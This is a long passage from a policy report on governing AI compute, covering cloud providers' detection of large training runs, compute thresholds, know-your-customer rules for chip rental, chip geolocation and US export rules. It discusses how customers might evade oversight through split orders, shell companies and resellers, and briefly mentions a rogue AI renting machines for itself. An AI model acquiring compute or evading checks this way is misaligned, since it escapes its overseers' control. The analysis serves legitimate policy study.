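Few customers could rent 29,000 H100s unnoticed. The chips would fill about 3,600 machines, 14 times as many as AWS lets one organization reserve for a single date through Capacity Blocks. The run would take 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A new customer would have to negotiate a deal of that size with the provider's staff.

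The number of chips needed falls as hardware improves. Fewer than 13,000 of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, at 2.3 H100-equivalents each, would be enough. A developer willing to wait 200 days would need half as many chips of either kind. A reporting rule based on the number of operations therefore stays useful longer than one based on the number of chips.

A run of this size stands out only if the customer does not already buy far more compute. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The hypothetical $140 million run would be about 1.4% of that, so a provider could miss it among Anthropic's other work. To detect such a run by one of the largest developers, the provider would have to classify individual jobs, which is less reliable than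 reading a bill.

### Powerful models that stay below the threshold

The 10²⁶-operation threshold was meant to cover the most capable models, but many of them now fall below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms.

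backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would let developers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster big enough to use them. If strong models need less compute, smaller clusters that nobody is watching could be enough.

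Vladimir Nesov, another user of the forum, replied that the outcome depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its 2026 models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov's figures for those models are guesses, but there is better evidence for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported an Epoch AI estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for that model, which would take about 270,000 H100s for 100 days on the assumptions above. Some leading models are therefore still far above the threshold, though it no longer covers all of them.

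The obvious response is to lower the threshold. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI law, it called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

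But a run of 10²⁵ operations is much less conspicuous. It needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days and would cost around $14 million at the same assumed price. A customer could fit it within AWS's ordinary reservation limits by using fewer chips for longer. The provider would still have the billing records, but many more customers would exceed a threshold set at this level, including some who were not training a general-purpose model. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the system more dependent on classifying jobs correctly.

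Reinforcement learning, a training method behind recent progress, also makes classification harder. The model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so much of the work consists of running the model, as in inference. This stage can greatly improve a model. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored almost the same on a basic measure of text prediction, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities rose from 130 to 140. Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognize large-scale inference and the earlier stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text, but they made no such prediction for reinforcement learning.

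Anthropic would rather judge models by their abilities, their capacity to escape monitoring and the part AI plays in developing new systems. A cloud provider cannot measure any of these from billing or network data. If governments adopted these standards, providers could still help find developers that had not come forward, but someone else would have to test the models.

### Developers that own their chips or depend on an investor

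The argument for oversight through providers is strongest when the provider and the developer are independent companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are, or belong to, companies that run their own data centers. Google's cloud business, for example, would have to check on Google's own AI researchers. Together, the three developers accounted for about half of the compute that five leading developers were using at the end of 2025.

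Heim and colleagues recognize that the company would then be supervising itself. They suggest direct government inspections, whistleblower protections and licenses that a company could lose for false reporting.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed system. Each AI company would log the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of all its computing jobs. It would then publish how much of its compute went to making AI more capable, as opposed to work such as serving customers. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that additional auditing could keep the error at around 6% even if companies had strong incentives to cheat. That figure comes from their analysis, and the system has not yet been tried on a company that wants to hide something.

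Some outside scrutiny may come sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and says that it will give independent evaluators access similar to that of its internal risk teams. This would let them check facts that a cloud provider never sees. But Anthropic is doing this voluntarily, and a regulator also needs information about companies that do not volunteer it.

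Financial ties create a similar conflict of interest even when the companies are separate. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides of such a partnership profit from fast progress, which gives them a reason to collude on false reports. An investor that also earns billions from renting out chips would lose revenue and hurt its own investment by cutting the developer off. Governments could limit these partnerships through competition law or require more outside checks on them. A simpler precaution would be to minimize the provider's discretion by having it send a fixed set of billing records to the regulator, which would decide what to do.

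### Training divided among several providers

A provider can add up one customer's compute use across all of the provider's data centers, but it can't see what the customer uses at a competitor's. Two providers could each host half of a training run that exceeds the reporting threshold, and neither would see enough compute to require a report.

Heim and colleagues propose measuring the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose a customer uses 29,000 H100s for 50 days and then leaves. At the speed assumed above, it has performed only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but it was computing fast enough to reach 10²⁶ in 100 days, so the provider could flag it. Measuring the rate catches a customer that switches providers partway through, but works less well if the customer uses fewer chips at each of several providers at the same time.

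Their other reply is that a customer would have to split the work among too many providers. In 2024, each new generation of leading models used roughly ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold was just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. Few providers have that many chips, and coordinating them would be slow and expensive. This argument was reasonable when the largest models were clearly the most capable, but it does little to address strong models that need fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

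Providers could also share information with one another, or a regulator could collect it from all of them. The regulator seems the better choice, because competitors that exchange details about their largest customers could violate competition law. Divided training would not be suspicious by itself, since Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training across more clusters simply to get enough chips. The regulator would need to know which customer is behind each account, which is one purpose of know-your-customer rules, and then compare the developer's total compute with what it had reported.

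### Oversight when inference matters more

Existing compute thresholds count the operations used to train a model but not those used to run it. This matters more now that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a model that answers in one pass needs 10²⁶ training operations to gain an ability, while a model trained with only 10²⁴ might achieve the same by using more compute for each answer.

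Ansari's paper, published in September 2026, assesses 20 ways to govern inference. It divides them into monitoring what a system does, verifying that the monitoring is accurate, and enforcing limits.

| Purpose | Methods | Based on technology in commercial use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 4 | Counting the text processed per request; logging which region served it |
| Verification | 7 | 4 | Signing records of an AI agent's actions; reporting test results |
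| Enforcement | 7 | 7 | Limiting the number of requests; restricting regions; switching a system off |

Fifteen of the 20 methods are thus based on technology that companies already sell. Ansari cautions that this does not make them good enough for a regulator. The paper considers 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of skill with four roles, such as an ordinary user or the company that deploys the model. None of the methods is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Even the method with the widest coverage, signing records of an agent's actions, is adequate against only five of the 12. People who can retrain a model may remove safeguards inside it, though controls on the surrounding platform can still work.

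These ratings are judgments based on the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, not tests of their systems. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 methods for readiness and gave the same rating for five. The assessment largely excludes inference on people's own computers, where many of the controls would not work because no company sits between the user and the model.

The company that serves a model holds most of the useful records, and it may not be the company that runs the chips. If a developer rents machines from a cloud provider and offers a chatbot on them, the developer can count each user's requests, while the cloud provider sees busy chips and network traffic. The provider could estimate how much inference was happening and shut it all down, but it could not pick out one dangerous user. When a cloud company sells access to a finished model itself, it may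 have both kinds of information. Rules for inference would therefore have to cover both the companies that serve models and those that rent out chips. Heim and colleagues deliberately left companies that serve models out of their definition of a provider.

### What customers need to keep secret

Monitoring a training run mostly reveals what a company is doing, so it raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring individual inference requests, which can reveal what private individuals ask an AI system. But a developer's code, data and finished model are secrets that may be worth billions of dollars, and customers would avoid a cloud provider that was free to read them.

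Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a government could use a safety program to gather intelligence. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US used its surveillance powers to compel Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. If customers expect new reporting rules to lead to more surveillance, they may move to countries with less oversight, where the regulator can no longer monitor them.

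Much of the proposed oversight requires only billing and performance data from very large customers. A provider could keep this data to itself unless it had good reason to suspect a violation. If the customer were in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government instead of the US government. These limits would protect most customers well, but they would not satisfy the many developers that consider the size and timing of their training runs secret.

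Another solution is confidential computing, which runs a job in a sealed-off part of a chip called a trusted execution environment. The hardware can sign a statement about what ran there without revealing the code or data. A developer might use this to prove it had run a particular safety test. The H100 has the necessary hardware, but as of May 2026 none of the four companies in Ansari's study offered such proof for ordinary requests to its models. Ansari expects they could add it within two or three years. Confidential computing also hides the contents of a job from the provider, so it helps oversight only if the rules specify which facts a customer has to prove.

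### Checking where a rented chip is

A regulator may also want to check that chips are in the country the provider claims. The region logs that cloud companies offer customers are weak evidence of this. According to Ansari, they record where a request arrived and where the company sent it, not the physical location of the chip that processed it.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested a method that an ordinary customer can use without the provider's help. It measures how long a signal takes to reach the rented machine and return. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the machine can be no farther away than

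½ × round-trip time × ⅔ × speed of light.

A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, for example, means that the machine is within 79 km of the measuring point. Each measuring point with a known location defines a circle in this way, and the machine must be where the circles overlap.

Alpay and Alpay used this method on a rented B200, with 169 measuring points around the world. After they discarded one physically impossible reading, the rest placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The result for a V100 was less precise, at 270 km, because the nearest reliable measuring point was farther away. In an earlier test with fewer points, the method could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

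An accuracy of 44 km is enough to distinguish Austin from Dallas, which Google's region names do not do. It would usually identify the country as well, but a large data center in Nusajaya, Malaysia, is so close to Singapore that a 44 km error could place it there.

A dishonest host can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the machine that answered is nearby. A slow reply proves very little. Even a nearby machine may only be relaying messages to a chip elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay try to rule this out with a "fingerprint" of the chip, based on tiny differences in the time its processing units take to reach its memory. One chip's fingerprint stayed almost unchanged through six hours of heavy use, and the method always distinguished that chip from another. But the two chips were different products, so the test does not show that the method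 can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work for that.

The fingerprint also has to be on record before anyone can check it, and a regulator interested in a 10²⁶-operation training run would have to record the fingerprints of tens of thousands of chips. A provider with something to hide can also refuse to run the test. For now, the method is more useful to a customer who wants to check a rented machine, or to a provider that wants to prove it is telling the truth.

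## Know-your-customer rules for large compute buyers

A cloud provider's billing records show how much compute an account has used, but they may not identify who controls the account. Banks face the same problem, and US "know your customer" (KYC) rules require them to find out who their customers are. Several proposals would extend this duty to companies that rent out AI chips. The US Commerce Department published a detailed draft rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it by December 2026.

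### How KYC works in banking

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, based their plan for AI compute on the rules for American banks. A bank must identify its customers and verify their identities. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank then judges how risky each customer is and examines the risky ones more closely. It also watches accounts for unusual activity and reports anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that also investigates and enforces the rules.

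Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, other banks began to file far more reports, and customers became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split large sums among several days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, called "structuring", a crime.

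The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the US and $274.1 billion worldwide complying with financial crime rules in 2022. KYC accounts for only part of these totals.

This history is good evidence that KYC rules without penalties achieve little. It is much weaker evidence that KYC prevents crime, because a rise in reports does not show how much money laundering they stopped.

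### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim would apply KYC only to customers whose total computing passes a threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models in 2023. Only a handful of models had used that much, and anyone able to spend the estimated $50 million needed to train a model like GPT-4 could handle the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, and could lower it as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a dangerous model, or raise it if society became better at managing the risks.

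A provider would have to collect a company's proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, it might also collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. It would check these details against official registries, ask what the compute was for, and keep records of which customers it accepted or refused.

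The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. The customer might be on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organizations that American exporters need a license to supply. Other warning signs would be strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

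The government could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. It could fine providers that deliberately ignored the rules and pay employees who reported violations. Egan and Heim would put a new Commerce Department unit in charge. They add that identity checks would help stop a rogue AI system from renting machines for itself, since the provider would have to find a real legal entity behind the account.

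### An imagined customer

Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to common estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Larkfield, an imaginary startup in Singapore, opens an account with an American provider and rents 64 H100s for 100 days. If the chips average 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of the threshold. The provider asks only for the usual contact and payment details.

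Larkfield then asks for 6,000 H100s for 100 days, which would cost about $29 million at $2 per chip-hour. That order alone would exceed the threshold, so the provider starts the full checks before giving Larkfield access to any of the chips. Larkfield supplies its company documents and explains that it is training a language model for banks. A holding company owns 30% of Larkfield, so the provider has to find out who owns the holding company. It also checks everyone's names against the sanctions list and the Entity List.

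If nobody can explain where the holding company's money comes from, Larkfield matches a high-risk profile and the provider reports it to the Commerce Department. If Larkfield instead produces convincing bank records, the training run begins. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. Larkfield triggers these after about 47 and 76 days and crosses the threshold after about 95 days.

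The warnings matter more for a customer that grows through many small orders. If it reaches the threshold before completing the checks, the provider cuts off its access. Egan and Heim expect this to be rare, because most customers either use far less compute than a leading developer or cross the threshold with their first big order.

A customer can also cross the threshold without training a model that large, because developers run many experiments during a project. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute can be two to four times that of the training itself, so Larkfield's final training run might use only 5 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold based on an account's total compute will include some developers of smaller models, but the provider can at least calculate that total from bills.

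### Why rent chips to a customer you might not sell them to

When Egan and Heim wrote, Chinese companies could still rent the chips that US export controls kept them from buying, though a bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, mainly because rented chips are easier to control than sold ones. An exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a powerful cluster that the US cannot see. A rented chip stays in the provider's data center, where the provider can measure its use and cut off access at any time. The US could therefore let a Chinese company rent a modest amount of computing power, but not enough to train a leading model. Egan and Heim also argued that a complete ban would drive customers away from American companies and encourage China to build its own alternatives.

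This argument is strong for chips but weaker for models. Suppose that on day 60 the provider notices large amounts of data flowing from Larkfield's machines to a country of concern, and the government orders a pause. Larkfield immediately loses access to the chips, but it keeps any copy of the half-trained model that it has already downloaded and could try to finish the training elsewhere. The power to suspend a customer is therefore most useful early in a training run and of very little use after the run ends.

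Renting also depends on identifying the customer correctly, whereas an export ban on a whole country applies to every buyer there. Egan and Heim accept that some customers are too risky to serve, and recommend requiring providers to get a license before supplying above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List.

### From hackers to AI models

The US attempt to make KYC compulsory for cloud companies began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for attacks and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers.

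President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers, companies abroad that rent American computing capacity and then rent it to others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) put both orders into one proposed rule. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named competition from China as a particular focus, according to ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*.

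### Who and what the proposed rule covered

The draft applied to "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS), meaning computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The definition included free trials, shared machines, dedicated servers, and services that speed up or relay internet traffic, but not domain name registration.

A "U.S. IaaS provider" was any American person or company that offered such a service, including American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies, but not their foreign subsidiaries. A beneficial owner was someone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had "substantial control" over it.

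The draft covered AI models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", but did not say how large a model had to be to qualify. Commerce would publish the technical criteria later. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that this wording could include every sufficiently large model. The uncertainty made it hard for a provider to judge how many reports it would have to file.

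### What providers would have had to do

Every provider would have needed a written program for identifying customers. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and phone number, along with the names of any beneficial owners. It would also have had to record the IP addresses the customer used to access the account. Providers could have chosen how to verify this information, as long as they reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have had to keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify every year that their program was up to date.

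The proposal differed from Egan and Heim's scheme in several ways.

| | Egan and Heim | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the provider verifies | Customers above a compute threshold | All foreign customers, whatever their size |
| American customers | The same checks | The provider establishes that they are American |
| Owners' government ID numbers | Suggested | Not required |
| What triggers a report to the government | A high-risk customer | A foreign customer training a large AI model |

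A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run after learning of it. Commerce defined knowledge broadly enough to cover a provider that deliberately avoided finding out. The report would have given the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the finished model. It would also have listed any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed a model.

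In one of Commerce's examples, an American cloud company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train such a model.

Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts held by a particular foreigner, or by anyone in a particular country, if there was a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks. These measures would have lasted up to a year unless Commerce renewed them. A company that broke the rule could have faced a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A deliberate violation could have led to 20 years in prison.

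Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough program to detect and stop abuse. In deciding, Commerce would have considered whether the provider helped police investigations and shared data about threats with other companies. The exemption would not have covered the reports on AI training.

### Comments for and against

Commerce had asked for comments on the identity checks in September 2021, before AI was part of the plan, and received 21 responses. Many supported broad record-keeping duties. Some opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would undermine the order's purpose.

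Critics argued that skilled hackers would get past the checks, that honest companies would pay for them, and that foreign customers would move to providers in other countries. Others worried about conflicts with European privacy law. The Commerce Department adopted several of their suggestions, including flexible verification methods and an exemption for foreign subsidiaries.

In *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, Slack, Duffy and fellow lawyers called the duties in the 2024 draft "comprehensive and potentially burdensome" and compared them to those in the financial industry.

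### What happened to the proposal

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the source of the AI-training reports and the duties for foreign resellers. The identity checks come from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed himself, so Commerce could still finalize them.

There is little sign that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) plans to finalize the cloud rule. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main projects for BIS: new export rules for AI, a process for copper tariffs, and looser export controls on drones. Significant rules normally go through White House review before publication. On December 4, 2026, the White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had 187 entries, and the only one from BIS concerned equipment for separating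 lithium isotopes, so a final cloud rule was not imminent. The list did include new anti-money-laundering rules from FinCEN and three banking regulators.

It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as not yet enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry based on a copy from March 2025. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg published a selection from Commerce's 2025 agenda that does not mention the rule among those planned, completed or withdrawn.

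Export controls have since taken over some of the same customer checks. In May 2025 BIS published guidance that, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn, raised the level of checking it expects from companies that transfer advanced chips, including to or from cloud providers. The law firm Miller & Chevalier lists some of the warning signs in the guidance: a customer with no online presence, an address at a mail center or private home, or no apparent business reason to train AI models. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) reports that a senior BIS official promised larger penalties for companies that ignored such signs. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips leads to further customer checks. All of these measures aim to keep chips from particular foreign users, and the government would not learn from them which American companies were training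 the largest models.

California came closer to Egan and Heim's idea with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, that rented enough compute to train a model above the bill's threshold. The operators would also have had to be able to shut down that customer's work quickly. The EU's AI Act instead puts the duty on developers, who must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches the Act's compute threshold.

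### What providers already check

Where the law doesn't require customer checks, cloud companies decide what to check based on their own business needs. The 2021 comments described no standard set of information, although providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Egan and Heim think providers probably also look for customers who pose as several people to get around the terms of service.

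Providers find out more about their largest customers. Egan and Heim suggest that some providers may already do something similar to KYC when they negotiate a large order, to make sure they will be paid. But a company that pays in advance can satisfy a provider worried about unpaid bills even if nobody knows who owns the company.

At least one large provider, Microsoft, has called for a legal know-your-customer duty, in its 2023 policy paper *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. Egan and Heim see this as useful goodwill but warn that a government with little technical expertise could end up with rules that suit the companies it regulates.

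### Cost, small providers and privacy

Commerce estimated that its rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate covers 25 providers and no American resellers, while the high estimate adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not resell computing. Even the high estimate is less than half a percent of the $40.7 billion that compliance with financial crime rules costs in the US, but it excludes foreign resellers' costs. Commerce could not estimate the benefits in dollars.

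Much of this cost arises because the same rule covers both hacking and AI. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so Commerce refused to exempt small companies, though it did allow resellers to adopt their supplier's identification program instead of writing their own.

A rule that covered only the training of large AI models could spare most small providers, which have too few chips to train them. Such companies evidently considered the 2024 proposal important, since *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) comes from i2Coalition, a trade group made up mostly of small and medium-sized businesses, including web hosts and domain registrars.

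A compute threshold would also protect the privacy of more people. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have had to collect personal details from all their customers, including Americans, to find out which ones were foreign. Commerce tried to reduce the privacy risk by requiring providers to secure the records and restrict which employees could see them. Egan and Heim's scheme would collect more sensitive information, such as home addresses, but from far fewer people. It seems better on balance, since most people who rent a server would never have to take part.

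That advantage would shrink if the government lowered the threshold to include efficiently trained models, but the affected customers would still be a tiny fraction of those who rent cloud servers.

### Shell companies, resellers and split orders

A shell company, which exists mainly on paper, can hide who is renting the chips. The definition of a beneficial owner makes this easier than it should be. If five people each own 20% of a company, none reaches the 25% ownership threshold, and the provider has to name them only if it can tell that they have substantial control.

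Egan and Heim hoped a new FinCEN rule would help by making companies registered in the US report their owners from January 2024, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the US. Government investigators could still follow their other suggestion and investigate suspicious customers directly, because so few customers would be above the threshold. This would be impossible for the millions of companies with bank accounts.

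Resellers are harder to deal with because the original provider may not know their customers. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. A provider that learned of a failure would have had to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix it. But a dishonest reseller could supply convincing paperwork for a customer that the provider never meets. The provider would still see thousands of chips working together on one job and could demand to know who was behind it, so a reseller would find it harder to hide a large AI customer than a hacker.

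A customer could also try to evade the rules by renting from several providers, as some bank customers split up their deposits, though a training run is much harder to split than cash. For providers that want to look for such customers, Egan and Heim recommend private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. They also want the US government to publish guidance on how providers can share information without breaking competition law.

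### Customers who move abroad

Someone who rents a single server can easily switch to a European company to avoid showing identification. A developer that needs 6,000 H100s has far fewer alternatives, since American companies run most of the cloud regions that offer accelerators. The US could also threaten to withhold chips from countries whose cloud providers don't identify their customers.

Egan and Heim would rather the US persuade other governments to adopt the same rules. They expect that if the US acted alone, privacy-conscious customers would gradually move to places with weaker rules, and American companies would lose some of their lead. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989. It sets KYC standards for banks and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them, so banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries more cautiously. A similar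 body for compute could start with Japan and the European countries that host many data centers.

The 2024 proposal's definition of a provider excluded foreign subsidiaries, so customers such as Larkfield might have avoided the checks by signing with the American provider's subsidiary in Singapore. The checks would then have applied only if the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller.

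## Export rules that govern where chips go and who may use them remotely

Know-your-customer proposals would regulate cloud companies directly, but the US has relied on export controls, which regulate the chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited how much of its AI compute a company could keep abroad, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. A different rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license when a data center abroad lets Chinese companies use more computing power than about 758 H100s provide.

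### Why renting out chips was not an export

Export controls apply to items, meaning goods, software and technology. A company may need a license to export an item from the US, to reexport it from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. Renting out time on a computer does not move an item. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

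The opinion became much more important after October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. BIS later also required licenses for sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. A Chinese company then needed a license to buy H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company. Malaysian data centers became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation discussed in Parekh's *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (2026).

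Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this arrangement, and for good reasons. One, which Egan and Heim gave in 2023, is that a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. But that argument is strongest when the provider answers to the US government, and a Malaysian company with no American owner may not do so.

In May 2025 BIS narrowed the gap slightly. It warned that a supplier might need a license if it knew a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company with ordinary commercial plans could still rent access to the chips.

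### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It would have required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, would have faced few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, would have remained cut off. All other countries, including Switzerland, India, Israel and 17 of the 27 EU members, would have faced limits on how many chips they could receive.

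Large cloud companies from the US and the 18 allies could have applied for a general approval, which would have let them build data centers in the middle group without a license for each shipment. In return, they would have had to accept limits on where they kept their AI computing power:

- An American company had to keep at least 50% of its total in the US.
- No approved company could have more than 25% of its total outside the US and the 18 allies.
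- No approved company could have more than 7% of its total in any single country outside the US and the 18 allies.

An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in Malaysia.

The 50% minimum would probably have changed little, since the US already has about two-thirds to three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. The 7% limit was stricter. DayOne's site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. Under the 7% limit, a company would have needed 4 million in total to put that many in Malaysia. Google had enough, with about 5 million at the end of 2025, but Meta had only about 2.3 million.

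Companies from the middle group could have applied for a separate approval that capped each company at about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. G42's site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates could have about six times as many by 2028. For most other buyers, the rule set a quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) per country through 2027.

These limits would have made the existing concentration of compute a legal requirement. They would also have required approved companies to report where their chips were, which no public source shows.

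Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also mentions protests from the industry and from US allies. The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, until the remote-access rule formally removed it. Companies never had to comply with the caps, so there is no evidence of how cloud companies would have responded to them.

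### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the new rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which means it applies at once and the public can comment afterward, in this case until January 19, 2027. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

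Under the main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to certain data centers. These are data centers that will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country in "Country Group D:5". That group consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China.

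The US can apply this rule to foreign companies because it claims authority over the chips themselves, including chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it removed the Diffusion Rule. A Malaysian operator of Nvidia chips therefore has duties under US law even if no American company owns or runs any part of its data center, which means the rule covers operators that the US government can't reach through American cloud companies.

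The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data center in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later rents a large number of them to a Chinese company, the owner or operator needs a license for the change. BIS treats the new use of the chips as a transfer, so it can restrict the rental without declaring the rental itself an export. In Wiley's view, the rule considerably narrows the 2009 opinion but does not entirely overturn it.

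Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". For a foreign operator, the most obvious danger is losing access to the next generation of chips. The rule also includes statements about whether earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable", and operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have good reason to contest them.

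BIS will review license applications case by case, so it could allow some services and refuse others. A data center planning several years ahead therefore cannot know which services BIS will allow.

### What the threshold means in chips

The rule applies when customers from the listed countries have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96,

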